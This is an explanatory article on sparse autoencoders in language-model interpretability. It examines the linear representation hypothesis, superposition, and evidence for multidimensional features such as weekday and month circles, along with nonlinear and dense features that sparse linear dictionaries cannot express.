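# Multidimensional, nonlinear and dense features that sparse linear dictionaries cannot express

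## Sparse linear dictionaries and what they assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a landmark or a bug in a program. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into variables and the procedures that work on them. Sums of a few directions describe some variables better than others. Weekdays may lie on a circle, quantities may lie along a curve, the strength of a signal may change its meaning, and some signals are present in a large share of all text. It is easy to confuse whether such a structure exists, whether the points between its known values mean anything, and whether the model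 computes with it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most SAE work on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, looks at the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

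The individual coordinates of this vector have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the weights of every layer to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The neurons inside a layer do have preferred axes, but they are often no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which need not line up with any coordinate or neuron.

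### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ latents, where a latent is one unit of the SAE and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, put the common designs into one form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

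$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The encoder, in the first line, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets low values to zero. The result is one non-negative number per latent, and most of these numbers should be zero. The decoder, in the second line, scales each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the latent's value, then adds up the scaled directions and a fixed offset. Training lowers the loss in the third line, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that use too many latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

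SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. An L1 SAE uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalizes the sum of all latent values. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to GPT-4. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalizes L0, the number of active latents.

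The L1 penalty shrinks activations, which matters for any code that depends on magnitude. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to match a true value $a$ with its activation $f$, the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every active latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and a signal of $\lambda/2$ or less disappears. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because they separate choosing which latents are active from estimating their size.

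In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three L1 SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

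One weakness of SAEs comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. Finding the best sparse code for an activation is a hard optimization problem, which classical sparse coding solves separately for every data point. An SAE encoder makes a single pass instead, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that this can return a worse code than the same dictionary allows. Bricken and colleagues chose the single pass partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE is built much like the model's own layers. That seems a fair reason, but it means that when an SAE encodes some structure badly, the cause may be the encoder rather than wrong directions in the dictionary.

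### The two claims in the linear representation hypothesis

The case for SAEs rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two claims:

1. Each feature, meaning a variable that the model itself represents, lies along one line in activation space.
2. An activation is a sparse sum of such features.

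In symbols, $x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i$, where each $f_i$ is a single number, each $v_i$ is a fixed direction and most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. An SAE builds in both claims. Each latent has one decoder direction and can only scale it, and the sparsity penalty (or the limit of $k$ active latents) encourages sums with few nonzero terms.

Engels and colleagues dispute only the claim that each feature lies along a line. They still treat a representation as a sum of features, but a feature may consist of a few numbers, each multiplying its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularized the hypothesis, did not separate the two claims and called a representation linear if features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition mixed up features being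 one-dimensional with features being mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. He thought the second property mattered far more, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, while a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a model's weights.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples can refute the strong version, but almost nothing can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that a given counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature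 and dataset. They also count SAE papers among those that assume the hypothesis to justify a method. The weak version is enough to explain why an SAE finds some interpretable latents, but it doesn't justify treating the whole dictionary as a list of the model's variables, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct everything in the activation, including anything that isn't represented linearly.

### Superposition

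If each feature needed its own dimension, a model with a few thousand dimensions could hold only a few thousand features. Superposition lets the model store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. It relies on few features being active at once.

Suppose five features have directions in a plane at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, towards the corners of a pentagon. If only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with value 1, the dot product of the activation with each direction is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The nonzero values for inactive features are interference, and a threshold of 0.5 removes them all. If the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active with value 1, their sum is a vector of length 0.62 at exactly 72 degrees. The dot products are then 0.19 for each active feature and 0.62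 for the inactive one between them. The sparsest explanation of this vector uses only the inactive feature, so a method that sees only the vector and prefers the sparsest explanation will choose the wrong feature.

Elhage and colleagues obtained this pentagon by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five.

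Real models have far more room for features, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with dimension. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when many features share a space, their squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the space's dimension. Four families of open language models fitted that pattern of strong superposition.

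The number of features active at once has the largest effect on how many dimensions are needed. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active together. If any decoding method is allowed, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice. If each feature must be readable by a single dot product, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice, and they proved that one cannot do much better. Doubling $k$ therefore takes roughly four times the dimensions, while with $k$ fixed, the same increase would let the number of features grow from $m$ to $m^4$. Giving each readout an offset and an activation function, as an SAE encoder does, does not reduce the required dimensions much. A handful of signals that are nearly always on would raise $k$ only slightly, but hundreds of them would make it a serious problem to store features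 this way.

### What a dictionary can fail to do

A dictionary may fail to reconstruct a structure, leaving part of the activation out of $\hat{x}$. It may reconstruct the structure but split it across latents that no one would recognize as a single variable, or it may need many active latents to reconstruct it. A dictionary can avoid one of these failures and still have another. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation, but the code is then no longer sparse.

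Even plain reconstruction is hard to judge, because a high score can hide a large loss in performance. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE. The SAE scored 98.2% on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

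Multidimensional features mainly challenge the assumption that a single latent can represent a variable. Suppose a variable needs a plane, as the weekday circle appears to. Three directions spread 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two latents active. But each latent covers only one direction, so none can represent the variable alone. The sparsity penalty makes this worse because it is larger for two active latents than for one. Engels and colleagues therefore argue that an SAE will tend to learn many directions within the plane, each close to some of the points. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly concludes that the standard objective favours extra directions inside a feature's subspace over a minimal set. An SAE can therefore have a low L0 while splitting one variable across many latents.

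The usual scores can miss a dictionary's failure to represent a nonlinear feature. If a weak signal along some direction means "first in the list" and a strong signal along the same direction means "second", one latent can reconstruct the signal exactly with an L0 of 1. But the latent's meaning changes with its value, so someone who doubles the value to strengthen a concept gets a different concept. The harm is more visible when features don't add. If the vector for one feature changes with the other features present, a fixed list of directions must either leave an error or include an extra direction for each combination. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fitted much better with a floor that remained however large the dictionary, and they suggested other kinds of structure in the activations as one possible reason. Unstructured noise is another, so the floor is weak evidence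 for nonlinear features.

Dense features conflict with the sparsity constraint. A signal along one direction that is active on 60% of tokens is easy to reconstruct. It can have its own latent or, if it takes both signs, a pair of latents with opposite directions, since latent values cannot be negative. Under an L0 penalty, representing the signal this way adds $0.6\lambda$ to the average loss, which is worthwhile if it lowers the squared error by more than $\lambda$ on the tokens where the signal is active. In a TopK SAE, the signal uses one of the $k$ active latents on all those tokens. Only a component that never varies avoids the sparsity constraint, because the decoder's offset absorbs it. Density can also make it harder to separate features into different latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always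 occur together, and dense signals come closer to that condition than rare ones do.

### Three meanings of "artifact"

Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. People with doubts of this kind often call a structure an artifact, a word used for three different complaints.

One possible explanation is that SAE training produced the structure, so the latents show a pattern that the activations do not contain, perhaps because of the penalty, the starting weights or the encoder's shortcut. Researchers can test this by looking for the pattern in the activations without an SAE, or by removing the suspected source from the activations and training again. They have suspected dense latents in particular of being produced this way.

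One can also object that the structure, though present in the activations, gets its shape from the statistics of the training text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies how correlations in data shape the arrangement of features in superposition. Lee and colleagues cite a related result on factual relations: a linear map from subject to object tends to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, and tends to be missing for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Such structure is an "artifact" only in a loose sense, since the model does represent it, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, which can be tested only by changing the activations and observing the output.

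Analysts can also create apparent structure through plotting or curve fitting. To plot high-dimensional data, they must first reduce its dimensions, usually by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They then choose which components to plot, and an analyst who expects a ring will try several. Curve fitting is even riskier. Given the average activation for each day of the week, some linear map plus a shift can send the seven averages to any seven points in a plane, including a perfect circle in calendar order, unless the averages happen to lie in a space of fewer than six dimensions. The same is true of seven unrelated words, so a fitted circle is evidence of circular structure only if it also predicts data not used in the fit.

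The analyst's choice of labels can also hide linear structure. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classifying each square as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

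## When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, and plotting one against the other always gives some shape, so finding a plane of activity inside a model is not enough to show a two-dimensional feature. For example, one feature might track how formal a text is and another whether it concerns sport. Treating the pair as a single variable would gain nothing. To claim that weekdays need a plane, a researcher has to show that the plane doesn't just combine two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues wrote a statistical definition for this purpose and used it to search two language models.

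### Separable features and mixtures

They define a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ that assigns $d_f$ numbers to every input in some subset of all possible inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. Applying $f$ to ordinary text produces a cloud of points in $d_f$ dimensions, denser where a value is more common. The definition concerns only this cloud.

A feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split its coordinates into two groups, $Rf + c = (a, b)$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

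$$\text{separable:}\quad p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

In a separable feature, $a$ and $b$ are independent. In a mixture, a fraction $w$ of the points have $b$ exactly equal to zero, written as $\delta(b)$, so they lie in a lower-dimensional space. The remaining points, with distribution $q$, lie elsewhere. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The separability condition rules out variables that often occur together but are unrelated, and the mixture condition rules out variables that do not occur together.

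A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud is the simplest reducible case. Even when the cloud is a tilted ellipse, rotating the axes to align with the ellipse makes the two coordinates independent, so the cloud is separable.

A one-hot code has one coordinate per category, equal to 1 for the category present and 0 for all others. If a model stored dog breeds this way, the beagle coordinate would be 0 whenever the poodle coordinate was 1. Such a code is a mixture, which matches the intuition that breeds are separate yes-or-no features.

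Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. The two occur together whenever a text names a place, but they are separate facts about it. To be separable, they must also be statistically independent, and in real text they are not. A place at the longitude of New Zealand is much more likely to be in the southern hemisphere than a place at the longitude of France. Strictly, then, the pair might count as irreducible. Whether a feature is irreducible depends on the text as well as the model. In a collection of documents that mentioned only Saturdays and Sundays, the weekday feature would be just two points on a line.

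A feature spread uniformly around a circle is irreducible. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are far from independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. The feature is not a mixture either, because any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have probability zero.

### The heptagon problem

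Weekdays, though, take only seven discrete values. Suppose a model placed them at the corners of a regular heptagon, each with probability 1/7. This feature is not separable. If $a$ and $b$ were independent, the points would have to form a rectangular grid. Because seven is prime, that grid would have to be a single row, but the corners of a heptagon do not lie on one line.

Read literally, the mixture condition makes the heptagon reducible. If we draw a line through any two corners and choose axes so that $b = 0$ on that line, two of the seven points have $b = 0$ and the other five do not. These disjoint groups satisfy the formula with $w = 2/7$. A line through only one corner also works, with $w = 1/7$, so the formula makes every feature with finitely many exact values reducible, including the paper's best example.

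Engels and colleagues also state the condition in words, saying that $a$ and $b$ cannot be active at the same time. They treat this as equivalent to the formula, but for a heptagon it gives the opposite answer. If $a$ and $b$ are never both nonzero, every point must lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Each line can pass through at most two corners, so the lines miss at least three of the seven, and the heptagon is not a mixture. The verbal version is closer to what they wanted, since it still counts the dog breeds as a mixture.

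Neither version of the definition works on real activations, because even slight noise can change whether a feature counts as reducible. Once noise spreads each corner into a small cluster, no exact line contains a positive fraction of the points, and a heptagon that was reducible by the formula becomes irreducible.

### Two graded scores

The paper therefore replaces the two conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

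$$S(f) = \min_{R}\, I(a; b)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero for independent variables, so a higher $S$ means a less separable feature. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right)$$

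Here $v$ and $c$ define a line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. The band around that line or surface has a half-width of $\epsilon$ times the points' typical distance from it. A higher $M$ means more of a mixture. Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. To estimate $S$ in two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles and sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle. To estimate $M$, they use gradient descent to find the best band.

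Working out both scores for ideal shapes gives a scale for reading the measured values.

| Cloud of points in a plane | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 |
| Three equally common dog breeds | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Seven corners of a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Twelve corners of a dodecagon | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Full circle | unbounded | 0.22 |

The heptagon's mixture index is still 2/7, because no band this thin can contain three corners. Its separability index comes from turning the heptagon so that three pairs of corners share a horizontal coordinate. The horizontal coordinate then takes four values and carries 1.95 bits of information, and the vertical coordinate fully determines it. The circle's mixture index is as high as 0.22 because a band placed along its rim contains a long arc.

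At this setting, the heptagon's score is close to the full circle's, while the score for the three breeds is far from both. The gap widens with more categories. Seven breeds in a one-hot code span six dimensions, and a flat surface through six of the seven points gives a mixture index of 0.86. The graded index can therefore separate seven values that share a plane from seven unrelated categories, which the exact formula cannot do. This is partly due to the choice of $\epsilon$, because as the band gets thinner, the circle's score falls towards zero while the heptagon's stays at 2/7. Engels and colleagues note that points between the corners would lower the mixture index. Their definition does not require such points, but they look for them separately with phrases like "very early on Monday".

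The scores have no cut-off. One of the paper's four synthetic clouds scored 0.26 on the mixture index and 0.25 bits on the separability index. Engels and colleagues label it irreducible in one place and likely separable in another. They concede that the result is a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

### Superposition with subspaces

With this definition in hand, the paper restates the superposition hypothesis. The activation $x$ on an input $t$ becomes

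$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

Each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates and is zero on most inputs. The matrix $V_i$ maps those coordinates into activation space. The subspaces need only be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces is at most $\delta$ in absolute value.

One can always split a plane into two lines, so an activation that fits this description also fits the older, one-dimensional version. The new hypothesis is stricter because it groups coordinates that depend on each other into the same $f_i$ and treats different $f_i$ as independent, while the older one allowed any amount of dependence between features.

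A model would have room for fewer features if each took up more dimensions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension $d$ of the space. If features have up to $k$ dimensions, their construction guarantees about $\frac{1}{k} e^{C d \delta^2 / k^2}$ of them, where $C$ is a constant. Going from lines to planes reduces this guaranteed number roughly as much as removing three quarters of the space's dimensions. They also proved a much higher upper bound, so the actual reduction may be far smaller. If the true number is close to the guaranteed one, training should push a model to store each variable in as few dimensions as it can.

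### How the search works

The search starts from a trained SAE and relies on a weakness of SAEs, their tendency to spend many latents on one plane. It has four steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In the simplest version, link every two directions whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
2. Run the SAE on a large set of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and keep the reconstructions. Skip the tokens on which no latent in the cluster is active.
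3. Apply principal component analysis to these partial reconstructions and project them onto components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
4. Look at the plots for known shapes, or compute both scores in each plane and average them.

Linking neighbours lets the method connect directions on opposite sides of a circle, which have a similarity of −1, through a chain of intermediate directions. On a circle centred at the origin, a threshold of 0.5 requires neighbours to be within 60 degrees of each other, so the SAE needs at least six directions around the circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct the plane, but the method would never join them. The search is therefore more likely to miss a plane when the SAE represents it with fewer directions.

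Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. On points from a single circle, an SAE with two latents had a sparsity loss of 1.93, while SAEs with ten latents reduced it to about 1.27 by spreading their directions around the circle. The directions differed between training runs, since no position on a circle is special. The researchers then mixed points from two circles in perpendicular planes and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Clustering separated the latents by plane and recovered both circles almost exactly. This test was easy because the planes were perpendicular, each point lay on only one circle, and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

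The search can also mislabel two independent one-dimensional features as a single two-dimensional feature. Suppose their directions are 50 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.64, so they may land in the same cluster. Unless both features are Gaussian, no rotation will make their coordinates independent, because a rotation cannot change the angle between them. The separability index will then be above zero. This would not happen if features were stored in nearly orthogonal directions, but near-orthogonality is part of the hypothesis being tested.

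### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues studied layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using a published SAE with roughly 25,000 latents. They divided the latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which groups items using all their pairwise similarities, and looked at plots of about half of the clusters. Three clusters showed rings in calendar order, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

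They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days of the week came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another way of combining the two scores put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the rank of months depends a lot on the formula. The ranking is a check on circles that people had already found by eye. It shows that they are unusual among clusters, but the paper has no comparable interpretation of the eight clusters that ranked above days.

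Seven weekdays can sit around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. An analyst who tries four projections of a weekday cluster therefore has roughly a 1% chance of seeing calendar order by luck. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so the month circle is much stronger evidence against luck than the more famous weekday circle.

The team found fewer circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on three of its layers, using more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was hard to run on so many latents, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5. On layer 8 this produced about 2,700 clusters. They inspected some 2,000 and again found days and months, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The weekday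 cluster survived moderate changes to the threshold, but it merged into one huge cluster when the threshold was too low and broke up when it was too high.

In the Mistral plots, but not the GPT-2 plots, "weekend" tokens lie between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" tokens lie between December and January. Neither word is one of the seven days or twelve months, and nobody fitted a circle to them, so their positions are better evidence of a meaningful arrangement than the ring itself.

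To check whether SAE training had created the circle, Engels and colleagues took Mistral's own activations on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and projected them onto the plane from the weekday cluster. These activations also formed a ring, so the circular arrangement exists without the SAE, although the SAE helped to find the plane.

### Why the circle is part of a cone

The weekday and month rings usually appear in the second and third principal components, and the ring of years in GPT-2 appears in the third and fourth. Engels and colleagues call the first component an "intensity" direction, meaning that it measures how strongly the cluster is active on a token.

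This follows from how the partial reconstructions arise. Latent values cannot be negative, and many of the directions in a cluster point roughly the same way, so the reconstructions tend to share a component along the cluster's average direction. A simple model of the weekday cluster is

$$r\,\big(m + \rho\cos\theta\; u + \rho\sin\theta\; v\big)$$

where $r$ is the strength of the signal, $\theta$ is the angle of the day, $m$ is the shared direction, and $u$ and $v$ span the plane of the circle. All three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If days are equally common and strength does not depend on the day, the variance along $m$ is $\mathrm{Var}(r)$, and the variance along $u$ or $v$ is $\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]/2$. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shared direction has more variance whenever $\rho$ is below about 0.71. Intensity is then the first component.

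At a fixed strength, the days form a circle whose radius is proportional to the strength. Stacking these circles gives a cone with its tip at zero. In the plane of the second and third components, more strongly active tokens lie farther from the centre.

In this picture the feature has three dimensions, one for strength and two for the day. Even if strength and day are independent of each other, no rotation separates them, because strength multiplies every coordinate. The definition therefore treats the whole cone as one feature. That seems reasonable, since an ordinary one-dimensional feature also combines a direction with a strength.

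The cone may also explain why the real weekday cluster scores worse than an ideal heptagon. In the plane with the clearest ring, Engels and colleagues measured a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits, compared with 0.29 and 1.95 bits for the ideal heptagon. Almost half of the points fit in one thin band. Weakly active tokens near the cone's tip probably account for part of this, because a band through the centre contains them regardless of their day. Unequal frequencies among the days would also raise the mixture index. The cluster still looks less reducible than a typical cluster in GPT-2.

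### Five circles in about 2,500 clusters

Engels and colleagues looked at roughly 2,500 clusters across the two models and reported five clear circles, all of them about the calendar. They say they don't know why they found so few, and list four possibilities: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find.

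The low count is weak evidence that multidimensional features are rare. The plots and scores cover two components at a time, so a feature that needs four dimensions could be missed unless one of its planes showed a familiar shape. Circles of named, ordered items are also the easiest structure for a person to recognize. A plane that combined two aspects of tone, for example, would look like a smear because there would be no labels to color the points by. But five examples from one domain cannot support a general claim about how language models store variables, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

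The paper also acknowledges that its definition depends only on where points fall, so it cannot show that later layers use a circle, or that they use both of its coordinates. The appendix gives an alternative based on intervention. For a given set of prompts, this method finds the smallest subspace such that copying its contents from one prompt to another always changes the model's answer to match. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional for that task. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because the alternative requires a chosen set of prompts and so cannot be used to search for unknown features. They also ran patching experiments for weekdays and months, so the evidence for those circles does not rest on the definition alone.

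### Later searches

Researchers have since searched other models and grouped latents in other ways. They have found more candidates, but the evidence for most of them is weaker than for the calendar circles.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reclustered the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For each cluster with more than three latents, it computed the ratio of the number of latents to the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variance among their directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. Because the measure leaves out a fifth of the variance, directions that were all equally similar to one another, with no shared plane, would still score between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 median is clearly above that range, which suggests that many latents share small subspaces, but the Mistral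 median is only a little above it. Neither result shows that the shared subspaces hold irreducible features.

Another option is to replace the SAE with a bilinear autoencoder. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses latents that multiply two dot products, $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$, where $l$ and $r$ are learned directions. Sums of these terms can describe curved surfaces such as cones, and an analyst can read the relevant subspace from the autoencoder's weights without running any text through the model. The paper's examples include an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and an off-centre triangle for different senses of the word "new". Two others, for verb negation and subordinating conjunctions, look like ordinary linear features. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common each shape is.

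In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for simplexes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts), using control groups for comparison. A model could use a triangle to represent its uncertainty between three possibilities, with certainty at the corners and mixed beliefs inside. If only the corners are occupied, the triangle is a one-hot code like the dog breeds, and therefore reducible.

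Levinson grouped 16,384 decoder directions by the low-dimensional subspaces they lie in and found 13 candidate clusters. He then tested whether a token's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Five clusters passed, either near the simplex's corners or in its interior, and none of the three random control clusters did. Only one of the five, which seems to represent grammatical person, also had support from steering. It scored 0.419, and the highest control score was 0.358.

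That margin is small, and the cluster passed the prediction test near the corners but failed it in the interior, so that test gives no evidence that the cluster represents blends. Four other clusters passed in the interior, but they were not given the steering test because another language model could not reliably identify what their corners were supposed to mean. No cluster in the study has evidence from both prediction and steering that it represents a true mixture of beliefs.

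Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, grouped latents by when they are active instead of by the directions they point in. Their method uses the Ising model from physics, giving each latent a base rate and each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Strongly coupled groups, of either sign, become candidate multidimensional features. On an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered structures for temperature, colors and political bias that the team already knew from labelled examples. It also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

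In a test by Bhalla and colleagues, decoder similarity failed to group the latents of known structures, which supports the suspicion that the original clustering was too weak to find everything. But they call their method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. None of the searches with new methods ranked the structures they found by the separability and mixture indices, so structures such as scientific uncertainty have not yet been through the test that the calendar circles passed.

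## The difference between multidimensional and nonlinear features

A circle is curved, but a circular feature can still be linear in one sense, because it can lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues titled an early version of their paper *Not all language model features are linear*. After a discussion among interpretability researchers, they added "one-dimensionally" to the title and a footnote conceding that their features are linear in this sense.

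Lying in a small subspace is a weak requirement, though. Some codes meet it even though no linear method can read them, so a useful definition of linearity must require more.

### Features that add and scale

Chris Olah distinguished linearity from one-dimensionality in a 2024 note for Anthropic, where he named the two properties of a linear representation "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". Intensity as scaling means that lengthening a feature's vector strengthens the feature without changing its meaning.

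A weekday circle can have both. If $u$ and $v$ again span the plane of the circle, a day at angle $\theta$ and strength $r$ has this vector in the plane:

$$r(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v)$$

Doubling $r$ represents the same day more strongly. Adding an unrelated feature's vector, nearly orthogonal to the plane, hardly changes the dot products with $u$ and $v$, so a later layer can still recover the day's position in the plane. The angle is not a linear function of the activation, but a layer can detect Tuesday by taking the dot product with Tuesday's direction. If the days are equally spaced, the correct day's direction always gives the largest dot product.

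Scaling restricts a feature's shape. The whole shape must shrink towards a single point as the feature fades, and every point must lie on a ray along which only the intensity changes. A change of meaning therefore requires a change of direction. A code breaks this rule if a weak signal means "first in the list" and a strong signal in the same direction means "second".

Olah's definition allows intensity to mean different things. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for a property such as loudness, magnitude may track how loud the described thing is. For a person or a landmark, magnitude more plausibly tracks how strongly the text points to that entity.

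The sum of two vectors has to represent both values when they belong to different features, but not when they belong to the same feature. On a circle of seven equally spaced days, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is about 25% longer than either. The circle therefore can't represent Monday and Wednesday together, although it can represent Monday together with an unrelated topic.

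Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity with little noise. He did not settle whether to require it, partly because the vectors for neighbouring points on a curved feature are nearly parallel and so hard to tell apart. A model may bend the curve into extra dimensions to separate them. If it does, the smaller principal components in a plot may carry information that looks like noise.

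### One feature or infinitely many directions

If every ray has a fixed meaning, each could count as an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Olah describes a linear multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of such features. This explains why probes and steering vectors can work on multidimensional features, since someone interested only in Tuesday needs only Tuesday's ray.

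He tentatively suggests two kinds of evidence for choosing between the descriptions. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that continuity favours a single feature. If a small set of directions is a particularly natural way to describe the whole shape, that favours a collection of separate features.

The two descriptions can be close. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They found ten latents, each active over a range of counts, that together closely reconstruct a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Linear regression predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but they concluded that the model does not store the count along one line. Regression can predict the count from a bent curve by finding one direction along which the curve keeps rising.

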